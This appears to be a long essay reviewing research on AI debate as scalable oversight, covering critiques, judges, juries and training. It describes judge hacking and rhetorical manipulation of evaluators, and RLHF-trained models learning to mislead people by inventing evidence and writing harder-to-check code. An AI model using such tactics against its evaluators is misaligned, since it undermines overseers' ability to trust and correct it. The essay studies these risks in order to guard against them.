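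In long documents and code, a debater can save the judge a search by pointing to the error. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses the example of an organiser checking a conference schedule for clashes. Comparing two entries is easy, but there may be hundreds of requirements. If the schedule breaks one of 500, an organiser who checks 50 at random will miss the problem 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues study a single model that answers a person's checks, so their organiser has to rely on chance. An opposing debater who had found the clash could name the two entries, and the organiser could confirm it in seconds.

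The hidden-story experiments are a fairly good model of this situation. The debaters have read something the judge hasn't, and the judge can trust a quotation because software has matched it against the text. Software can also check quotations from a report or a code base. The opponent still has to find the problem, which is harder in a million lines of code than in a short story. A quotation still can't prove that something is missing, but an annotator with the document open can at least search for it.

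Debate may still help when a question requires specialist knowledge and the missing facts aren't in any text the annotator has been given. In experiments with 507 people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy on unfamiliar scientific developments rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, although the debaters had no source text to quote. This is well below the 84% that Michael and colleagues' judges reached with verified quotations, but the questions and judges were too different for a close comparison.

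An annotator who can't check a medical claim has only one debater's word against the other's, as with the claim about Bali's airport. A debate over medical advice would therefore resemble the hidden-story experiments only if the debaters cited sources and the annotator had enough time and background knowledge to read them.

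## Is it the contest that helps, or a second opinion?

Adding an opponent to a consultancy gives the judge a second model's view of the answer and also lets the two models argue. If the second view accounts for most of the benefit, developers could drop the argument and show annotators a single critique, which costs less to produce and takes less time to read. Two earlier results point that way. In Kenton and colleagues' study, judges did about as well with one round of debate as with three, and in Parrish and colleagues' study, judges gained nothing from counter-arguments.

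### Critiques without replies

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries and tested whether the critiques helped people. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Annotators had to list every flaw they could find. Those who also saw eight critiques by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore, listed about 50% more flaws.

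A longer list could mean that people accepted bad suggestions. To check, Saunders and colleagues had some annotators write misleading summaries with a hard-to-spot flaw and record the flaw. Other annotators found the planted flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with critiques. The writers of these summaries also judged whether the flaws that others listed were valid. They accepted about the same share with critiques (71%) as without (73%).

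Most of the extra flaws were minor, and the biggest increase was in omissions, where a summary left out something relevant. The critiques also lowered annotators' average overall rating of the model's own summaries from 5.6 out of 7 to 4.9, so their unaided ratings hadn't accounted for flaws that mattered to them.

OpenAI later tried the same idea on computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT as follows:

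1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had caught it in a review.
2. The same contractor rates several critiques of the altered code, including whether each one caught the bug.
3. The ratings train the critic through RLHF.

Because the raters know of at least one real bug, they can tell when a critique misses it. On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had marked as flawless, mostly in tasks that weren't about code.

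McAleese and colleagues thought the human reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they sometimes didn't know, for example, a particular Python library. These reasons correspond roughly to overlooked points and unknown facts, both of which a single critique can supply.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques tended to catch more real bugs and invent more false ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled the balance by generating many candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

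reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised,

where a larger k favours longer critiques. Human reviewers helped too. When they started from CriticGPT's critique, they often deleted some of its comments, and the finished reviews caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, with fewer invented ones. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, a second person preferred these joint reviews to an unaided reviewer's more than 60% of the time.

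Neither study let the answer's author reply, so we can't tell from them whether a debate would have helped more. Invented bugs are a good reason to allow a reply, since the model that wrote the code has an incentive to point out that the bug isn't there.

### One critique against a full debate

Elasky and colleagues tested debates with and without replies in May 2026. One copy of a model, the proposer, answers a problem, and another copy, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. In the full version, both then make further speeches before a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. In the short version, the judge decides after seeing only the answer and the critic's first statement.

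The baseline was open consultancy, which Fabien Roger described in a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum. The consultant argues for the answer it believes, so it isn't handicapped by defending a wrong answer half the time.

A judge who trusts every consultant can still be accurate, so Elasky and colleagues used a measure called macro-F1. For right answers, and again for wrong ones, they calculated

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

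and averaged the two. If 75 of 100 answers are right, a judge who accepts everything is 75% accurate. But that judge's F1 is 0.86 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so the macro-F1 is only 0.43.

The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids. The table gives the gain in macro-F1 points (out of 100) and wrong answers accepted as a share of all the judge's verdicts.

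| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy → debate | Same verdict without replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 13.5% → 13.5% | 94% |
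| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 13.3% → 14.9% | 87% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers, and it didn't make them reject right answers more often. The gain in the first pairing is probably overstated, because the judge was instructed to be sceptical and build its own test of the answer, which made it worse at judging a lone consultant. With simpler instructions, the gain was 7.3 points.

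Almost all the improvement came from the critic's first statement. In the first pairing, under the original instructions, the judge scored 66 with the answer alone and 69 when the proposer also defended it. It scored 85 with the answer and one critique, and 83 with a full debate. Leaving out the replies also saved money. For Claude, it cut the cost per puzzle from about $1.55 to about $0.76.

Replies did not reduce the harm from invented objections either. In the first pairing, the judge rejected a right answer in 3.4% of cases with or without replies. With the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, replies cut wrongful rejections from 11.4% to 7.5% but raised wrongful acceptances from 11.1% to 14.9%. That judge seems to have become more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong.

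Elasky and colleagues also replaced the critic with a second consultant. Each consultant defended its own answer separately, and the judge assessed both. This made no significant difference in the first pairing (+2.1 points) and lowered the score by 5.6 points in the last. A second consultant was therefore no substitute for a critic, though debate hadn't helped in the last pairing either, and neither consultant had looked at the other's answer.

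### When a critique helps

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to succeed. The first is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In all five pairings, including the two where debate failed, the debating model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this advantage alone did not predict success. In the two that failed, the critic was no better than the judge at checking answers, or better by less than a point.

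A follow-up test supports this condition. Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the first pairing with a copy of the debaters' own model. The gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge did much better without a critic and about the same with one.

The second condition is that the judge checks what the critic says instead of repeating it. A judge does this in the programming task "Construct a tree". The program has to arrange n points in a tree, with one at the root and every other point below a parent. Each point's subtree is that point and everything below it, and the sizes of all the subtrees must add up to a given total s.

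The total is smallest when every other point is attached directly to the root. The root's subtree then has n points and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one, which makes 2n − 1. The proposer's program rejected totals below n but tried to build a tree for all others. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and one trivial case, found no problem and accepted the program.

The critic pointed out that the true minimum total was 2n − 1. The judge derived this itself and then tested the program on three points with a total of 3. The program should have answered that no such tree exists, but it built one with a total of 5, so the judge rejected the program. This is a clear case of an overlooked point, because the judge could do all the arithmetic but hadn't tried that input before the critic's comment.

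Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts from full debates and found that, in the successful pairings, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of them. In the gpt-oss pairing, that share fell from 82% with a consultant to 31% in a full debate. Another AI model scored the transcripts and no person checked its scoring, but scoring errors are unlikely to explain a drop that large.

There were only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so we can't tell how much each condition matters. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing both on a small sample of problems with known answers before relying on debate. Human annotators may find the second condition harder to meet, because checking a critic's claim takes time and sometimes expertise.

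In the successful pairings, the judge's score with a critic was within about three points of the critic's own score. A developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly. The judge is there in case the critic is dishonest, and critics in this experiment had no reason to be dishonest.

### How much of a contest was it?

Elasky and colleagues' debates were less adversarial than the game Irving and colleagues proposed. The critic could agree with the proposer, and both could win. The instructions for the programming tasks called the exercise a collaborative review. The results are good evidence that independent criticism helps, but they provide little evidence about the effect of rewarding one model for defeating another.

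They also understate how much the replies matter. In the three successful pairings, the critic agreed with the proposer in 70% to 79% of debates, which left little to reply to. For Claude, the critic disputed only 25 of 119 answers, and replies changed seven verdicts. If all seven were on disputed answers, replies changed more than a quarter of the disputed verdicts. But some of the changes were probably due to chance, and the seven together gave the judge only one more correct verdict.

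A verdict also doesn't show what a debate brought out. In one of the gpt-oss debates, the critic pointed out in its final speech that the program failed when the input was zero. It was right about the failure but misstated what the program would print. The judge still accepted the program, wrongly claiming that the code had a special rule for zero. The short version of the debate would have left out that speech and probably ended in the same verdict, so the two versions would have counted as equal, even though an attentive annotator could have learned about the failure from the longer one.

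Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) warn in *FindTheFlaws* that, conversely, judges may reject a flawed answer without identifying what is wrong with it. They built a collection of solutions in which experts have marked the errors, so researchers can check whether judges found the real flaw. For anyone hoping to recover unstated considerations, this check is a better test than counting correct verdicts.

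### Models that settle their own dispute

A more radical proposal replaces the contest with cooperation. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, took the idea from human mediation, where a mediator helps the parties find the point on which their disagreement depends, called the crux. Their procedure, presented at a conference in July 2026, works like this:

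1. Two models answer a multiple-choice question separately and give different answers.
2. Each reads the other's reasoning, lists every point of conflict and says which side has the stronger argument on it.
3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, then restates its reasoning and how confident it is.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, for up to five turns.
5. A weaker judge reads their final positions and chooses an answer, which may overrule both.

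One question asks for an intermediate result in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once. One model answers 6 and the other answers 3/7. A judge who couldn't solve the puzzle can still check that (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24, and that the model defending 6 has no complete solution. The hope is that debate can reduce harder disputes to something equally easy to check.

Jiang and colleagues used 620 difficult questions on which exactly one of the two models was right. They averaged the results over two pairs of models, two weak judges and three collections of questions. The judges were right 19.6% of the time alone and 49.2% after a debate in which each model had to defend its first answer. Choosing between the two answers at random would have done about as well as debate. The judges were right 57.0% of the time after reading the two models' separate arguments, with no exchange between the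 models, and 62.1% after disagreement resolution.

The 57.0% figure bears most directly on whether the contest helps. In eight of the twelve combinations of judge, models and questions, the judge did better with two separate opinions than with a debate between the same two models. The debates may have been too hard for such weak judges to follow. When Jiang and colleagues varied the judge for one pair of models, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but lost by about 3 points with the stronger ones.

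The judges contributed very little to resolving disagreements correctly. In the runs judged by GPT-4o-mini, the models reached agreement on 607 of 619 questions, leaving the judge only 12 disputes to settle. It accepted the agreed answer 605 times. The 62.1% success rate therefore mostly measures how often the model that was wrong adopted the other's correct answer.

A model sometimes gives way without having heard a better argument. When GPT-4o held the right answer, it abandoned it about 86% of the time. Always taking the stronger model's answer in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the whole procedure. But when Jiang and colleagues rebalanced the questions so that each model was right about half the time, disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations. On two of the three collections it was right between 60% and 77% of the time,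 so the models were doing more than deferring to the stronger one.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models sincerely try to find the truth, and say that dishonest models would undermine debate and disagreement resolution about equally. I doubt the harm would be equal. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for models that developers can't trust, and gave each model a reason to expose the other. Two cooperating models that share a false belief, or are both trying to mislead the judge, have no reason to expose each other.

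Agreement also does little to help an annotator who wants to know what they have missed. Dissent can disappear while accuracy barely changes, as happened in Shu's panel. The lists of conflicts from step 2 could be more useful to the annotator than the models' final answer.

### What replies might do in training

The models in Elasky's and Jiang's experiments had not been trained to win debates. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's shorter account of their work, describes two ways to read the result on replies. The pessimistic reading is that replies are useless and critics should be trained to make a single statement. The optimistic one is that current models can't yet make use of the later turns, but could learn to if training rewarded it.

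There is a good argument that the contest helps. Suppose training rewards a critic whenever the judge rejects an answer. If the proposer can't reply, the critic can win by inventing a bug that the judge can't check. If the proposer can reply by quoting the line of code that disproves the bug, this works less often, which gives the critic an incentive to make sound objections from the start. Once it does, replies will change few verdicts. Replies may therefore have been essential during training even if they change nothing afterwards.

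In one of Elasky and colleagues' transcripts, the critic worked through a correct program by hand, left out a step and said that the program failed. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same mistake. Training would need to correct this behaviour, and losing debates this way might teach a critic to check its work, provided the judge noticed who was right.

How much replies add should depend on whether the judge can assess a critique unaided. In the complexity theory analogy, each further reply lets the judge settle harder problems. But a judge who can test the objection directly, as with the tree of three points, doesn't need replies. An annotator may need them when a critic says that a response about shellfish is dangerous and the annotator can't tell whether that is true. Elasky and colleagues tested only code and logic, where objections are relatively easy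 to check.

Rewarding a model for winning debates could also teach it to give the answer it can best defend instead of the one it thinks most likely. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a model predicting the next word of a document, which may be fairly sure of one word without being able to explain why, and find another easier to defend. Saunders and colleagues found a related gap in a summarising task, where models were better at recognising poor summaries than at explaining what was wrong with them. They saw no sign of the gap closing in larger models. Critics trained to make a single statement have the same problem, because they too can pass on only what they can put into words.

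Training with a critic can help even without replies. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' maths experiment, the critic made a single statement and still improved the solver. A direct test of whether replies make a better critic would train one critic that faces them and another that doesn't, then count the real and invented flaws in each one's first statements on new problems.

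## Do judges take up what a debate brings out?

A debater can make the right point without changing the judge's mind. In 38% of the failed debates that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest side. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, the losing debater had often found the flaw in its opponent's logic. When this happens, the point appears in the transcript but not in the annotator's answer, which is what developers train on.

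### How many minds a debate changes

Carro and colleagues tested this with people in October 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten developments in science and technology that most laypeople know little about. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for research into them and then gave up.

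Each participant went through four steps:

1. They said which of two general statements they believed, such as whether or not anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants in each version of the experiment held the false general belief.
2. They chose between the two specific statements and gave their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. They read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of up to 100 words.
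4. They chose again and gave their confidence again.

The 507 participants were spread over five versions of the experiment. In the main one, 92 people each read one debate and judged it alone. In another, 80 people questioned a single consultant, who might be defending either statement. Converting the reported percentages back into numbers of people gives this picture:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
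|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 41 of 80 (51.3%) |
| Right afterwards | 53 of 92 (57.6%) | 39 of 80 (48.8%) |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The rise after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). The two groups started from different levels, so judges' changes of answer are more informative than their final scores. Consultants changed the minds of mistaken judges at least as often as debates did, but they were just as likely to talk a judge out of a right answer. Having an opponent in the debate seems to have protected judges who were already right.

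The judges' final accuracy was 57.6%, which is far from reliable and only 7.6 points above chance. With 92 judges, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so they may not have done better than chance at all. Of the 54 judges who began with the wrong answer, 35 kept it after a debater had spent three turns explaining why it was wrong.

The debate about supersonic flight suggests why. One debater pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The other denied that anyone had flown such aircraft reliably and argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who remembers Concorde can see that the first debater is right, but a judge who has never heard of it reads two confident, contradictory accounts, and the false one fits what they already thought.

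Participants' prior beliefs still affected their accuracy after the debate. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with the true general belief, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with the false one. The gap shrank from 42 percentage points to 26, so debate weakened the effect of belief bias without removing it, although neither group's improvement was statistically significant on its own.

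In a third version of the experiment, 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about another claim on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the first claim before the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that what people learn from a debate carries over to related questions. The result could easily be due to chance, but a real effect would be valuable because annotators could apply what they learned from one debate to later items.

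Judges' confidence is of some use to developers deciding which judgments to keep. Of the judges who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it, 61.3% were right, compared with 75% of those who gave a confidence of at least 85. But a developer who kept only these high-confidence judgments would discard nearly three quarters of the data.

Carro and colleagues told participants not to look anything up, and the debaters had no documents to quote from. An annotator with a search engine could have settled the Concorde question in seconds. The result therefore applies mainly to claims that an annotator can't check or won't take the time to check.

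### Judges with views on COVID-19

People might be harder to persuade on a subject they have already argued about. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims about the disease, 121 in all, before and after hearing from GPT-4o. In 448 sessions, two copies of the model debated the claim, and in another 448 a single copy argued for one side. The models had reference sources, and the judges could ask questions.

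Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% but raised sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was therefore large for mainstream judges (15 points) but not statistically significant for sceptics.

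The study is a weaker test of belief bias than it looks. Before hearing any arguments, sceptics were right 62.0% of the time in the debate sessions and mainstream judges 64.2%, so a person's general outlook hardly predicted their answers to specific claims. An example from Rahman and colleagues helps explain this: someone who believes in masks may still misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacterial and viral aerosols than surgical ones. By contrast, the general belief made a difference of 42 points in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

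Judges' confidence in the particular answer mattered more. Among judges who were wrong but at least 70% confident, a third switched to the right answer after a debate, compared with 61.5% of those who were wrong and less than 40% confident. Consultants did about as well as debates at correcting mistaken judges, whatever the judges' confidence, but turned far more right answers into wrong ones. Carro and colleagues found the same pattern on a different subject and with different models.

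The consultancy sessions also show that an advocate with no opponent is more persuasive when arguing for the right answer. When the consultant disagreed with the judge, 75% of judges who were wrong changed to the right answer, but 51% of judges who were right gave up theirs.

Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, so judges' confidence was slightly better than that baseline after debate and misleading after consultancy.

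### Model judges

Developers who use AI feedback would show debates to a model instead of a person. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to several models and found no consistent benefit. These are the results for six judges that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Higher (p = 0.044) |
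| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | Not significant |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | Not significant |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | Lower, not quite significant (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Lower (p < 0.01) |

Most of these judges already had most of the facts right, probably because the facts were in their training data, so a debate could add little and a false argument could turn many correct answers into wrong ones. The accuracy of Gemma, a very small model, fell to that of a coin toss. It may have repeated what it read instead of checking it, as one of the judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments seems to have done.

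The title *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is accurate about the size of the changes but could mislead someone choosing a judge. All five of the larger models were more accurate than the people by over 40 points before a debate, and they were still more accurate after it.

To create model judges that started out wrong, Carro and colleagues instructed some of them to hold the false general belief. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was assigned the false belief and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it was assigned the true one. Overall accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o. But Carro and colleagues told each model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that the results may partly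 reflect how each model resolved that conflict. Rahman and colleagues had more success with model judges given human-like personas, which were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 69.8% for the same kind of judge without a persona.

### Voting and discussion

Several judges together may do better than one judge who is right 58% of the time. Carro and colleagues tested this after the experiment by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. A majority vote within each group was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave 65.3%, up from 45.8%, the best result for people in the study.

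The difference between the two kinds of vote is two groups out of 72, which is too small to be a reason to prefer weighting. A better reason, in principle, is that weighting lets one annotator who knows the answer outvote two who are guessing, because one vote at 90 confidence beats two at 40. This works only if people who know something are also more confident, as they tended to be in this study.

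The gain from voting is about what we should expect if judges' independent errors cancel out. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 65% of the time. Reaching 90% would take about 40 such judges, and few developers would pay 40 people to read a debate about one answer.

Letting people combine what they knew through discussion did not significantly improve their accuracy. After reading a debate and recording their answers, 127 participants joined small online group chats lasting three to ten minutes, in which a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, with seven people switching to the wrong answer and six to the right one, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another version, 105 people each discussed the debate with two models that argued opposite sides.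 Their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change.

This is good evidence that talking over shared arguments doesn't help much. It is also discouraging for anyone who hopes that annotators will tell each other what they know, but it is weaker evidence on that point, because the people in each group had all read the same debate on a subject that few of them knew much about. They had little to tell each other, unlike a group in which only one member has been hospitalised by a shellfish allergy. To test that case, researchers would have to give each member a different piece of the evidence and see whether the others learned of it.

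When models judge as a panel, a member who is right can give way to a majority that is wrong. Carro and colleagues assigned true general beliefs to some judges and false ones to others, then let them discuss the debate. In panels made up only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The reverse was true in diverse panels, which mixed five models and gave each a different invented identity.

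| Panel | Correct minority gave way | Wrong minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| 3 identical judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 identical judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 diverse judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 diverse judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The reversal was statistically clear only in the panels of seven, where discussion raised the diverse judges' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% and lowered the identical judges' accuracy from 50.9% to 48.1%. Requiring identical judges to agree lowered their accuracy more, from 49.0% to 44.0%. The diverse panels differed in both models and identities, so it is impossible to tell which of these helped. The copies of Claude may also have followed the instruction to hold a false belief more firmly than the instruction to hold a true one.

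An annotator who alone knows a decisive fact always starts in the minority. If a group settles disagreements by majority, discussion will remove the judgment that developers would most like to keep. In the three-judge panels of identical models, correct minorities were slightly more confident than wrong ones (81.5 against 78.7) but gave way more often. Weighting independent votes by confidence would at least have taken that difference into account. Human annotators differ from each other more than copies of one model do, which gives some reason for optimism, though Carro and colleagues' human groups did not improve either.

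### Judge hacking

In the debates discussed so far, the debaters had no particular knowledge of their judge's weaknesses. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), argued that debate is vulnerable to judge hacking because debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots.

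Debaters can exploit a judge's errors because they choose which questions the judge has to settle. Suppose a judge is right about 90% of small factual questions and reliably wrong about the rest. A dishonest debater may have ten ways to argue its case, each ending in a different small question. If these are independent, there is a 65% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them, and the debater needs only one. Asking the same judge again won't help, because the judge would make the same mistake.

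UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists several sources of such errors, including limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. The theory of debate represents human judgment as an oracle that has none of these flaws.

There is now some direct evidence that people's verdicts can be moved in this way. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had models debate who was guilty in short detective stories with known solutions. The 369 people who judged the debates had not read the stories. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use one of four techniques:

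- **Anchoring**, which uses early information to colour how the judge takes what follows.
- **Verbosity**, which makes the speeches longer.
- **Fallacies**, such as misstating the opponent's position or offering a false choice between two options.
- **Jargon**, which makes ordinary reasoning sound professional.

They applied each technique to the side accusing the real culprit in some debates and to the side accusing an innocent suspect in others. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Switching the techniques from one side to the other would therefore change about 17 verdicts in 100. No single technique had a significant effect, although all four estimated effects were in the same direction.

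For comparison, Carro and colleagues' judges ended up 7.6 points better than chance. If rhetoric had as much effect there, a dishonest debater who used it alone could cancel the truth's whole advantage.

Parts of the design probably exaggerate the effect. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so they differed in more than length. Most importantly, the researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon, and debate depends on such replies. The experiment shows that rhetoric sways human judges when nobody objects to it. Letting the opponent object would test the proposal much better.

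### When a jury helps

Voudouris proposed replacing the single judge with a jury as a partial remedy. If jurors make different mistakes, a debater who targets one juror's blind spot will fail to persuade the others. But a jury does worse than a single judge if the jurors share a bias that makes each of them usually wrong, because their majority vote will be wrong more often than any one of them.

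A debater that can choose the question will look for one that most jurors get wrong. A jury's average accuracy therefore matters less than whether debaters can find any misconception that its members commonly share. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata make the same point in a paper on judge hacking and call for juries that hold up in the worst case. Carro and colleagues' own debaters argued for statements fixed in advance, so the results describe the average case.

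Their results with panels of identical models fit the warning about shared errors, since going from three judges to seven brought no significant improvement with either voting or discussion. They did not test voting among diverse models, the arrangement the argument for juries most clearly supports.

Recruiting a diverse human jury is hard because annotators from different countries and professions may still all trust a fluent answer, or all find a long one more thorough. A developer could give candidates questions with known answers and choose the people whose errors overlap least. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* instead considers how changes to the protocol could reduce the harm from shared errors, including how it uses counterarguments, when it consults a person and how judges are trained.

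### When the debaters are much stronger than the judge

Debaters are likely to improve faster than human judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight holds up as the gap grows. They borrowed the Elo scale from chess, on which a player's chance of winning depends only on the difference in ratings:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_other − E_overseer) / 400))

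An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has a 1/11 chance, or about 9%. Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings for overseeing and for resisting oversight in four games. They related both ratings to the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between chatbots' answers. In the debate game, the judge is the overseer and wins by choosing the correct side.

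They then estimated the chance of success when the overseer starts 400 points of general ability behind. Their method allows oversight in stages, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. The chance was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other games, which included finding a backdoor hidden in a program. Debate's figure is higher largely because a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, while random play almost never wins the other games, so at 51.7% the judge had almost no useful influence left. The chance generally falls as the gap grows, and for debate it levels off at about 50%.

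Engels and colleagues find another result somewhat encouraging. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges chose the right side more often, and more capable debaters were no better at getting the wrong answer accepted. They say this is to be expected when debaters oppose each other, presumably because a better liar also faces a better opponent. The result doesn't rule out that a strong debater could exploit a weak judge, since the debaters were only following instructions to argue a side.

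The choice of judge matters a great deal, which fits Irving and Askell's conjecture that debate helps only judges above some threshold of ability. But general ability seems a poor guide to which judges are above it. Carro and colleagues' participants knew less about the topics than any of the larger model judges but improved the most.

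## Does training debaters to win make them more informative?

Most of the debaters described so far were simply told to argue a side. Irving and colleagues proposed going further by training debaters so that winning or losing changes how they argue next time. This could teach them to look harder for facts that expose an opponent's error, but it could also teach them to exploit whatever sways the judge.

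### Winning over one evaluator

Ordinary RLHF shows what can happen when a model has to persuade an evaluator and no opponent argues back. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to write programs and to answer questions about long stories, giving an argument for each answer. Human evaluators then had ten minutes to test each program, or three minutes to check each answer against the story.

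The reward for the stories came from a model that imitated people's judgments. The reward for the programs came from passing two very simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a couple of simple tests of their own.

| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Imitated judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
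| Stories | Imitated votes between chatbots | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' correctness barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The evaluators' feedback suggests why. The story models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. In effect, the training selected for whatever these evaluators tended to overlook.

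The models had about 7 billion parameters and the evaluators were short of time, so the effects could be smaller or larger in other settings. But nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, and the rewards were ordinary. A lone consultant trained on a judge's approval would face the same incentive.

### Selecting the more persuasive argument

Khan and colleagues tested whether an opponent changes this. Like Michael and colleagues, they hid the story from judges and verified quotations from it. Each debater had up to 150 words per argument and each consultant had 300, so judges read about the same amount in both setups.

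Khan and colleagues did not train the debaters. They made them more persuasive by having a model write several arguments and a second model, which couldn't see the story either, pick the one most likely to convince the judge. This is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of arguments to choose from. With 16 to choose from, judges' accuracy was as follows:

| Judges | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
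|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The trend matters more for training than the averages do. Model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers, so selection had more room to improve their defence of wrong ones. In debates, however, the right answer gained more from selection.

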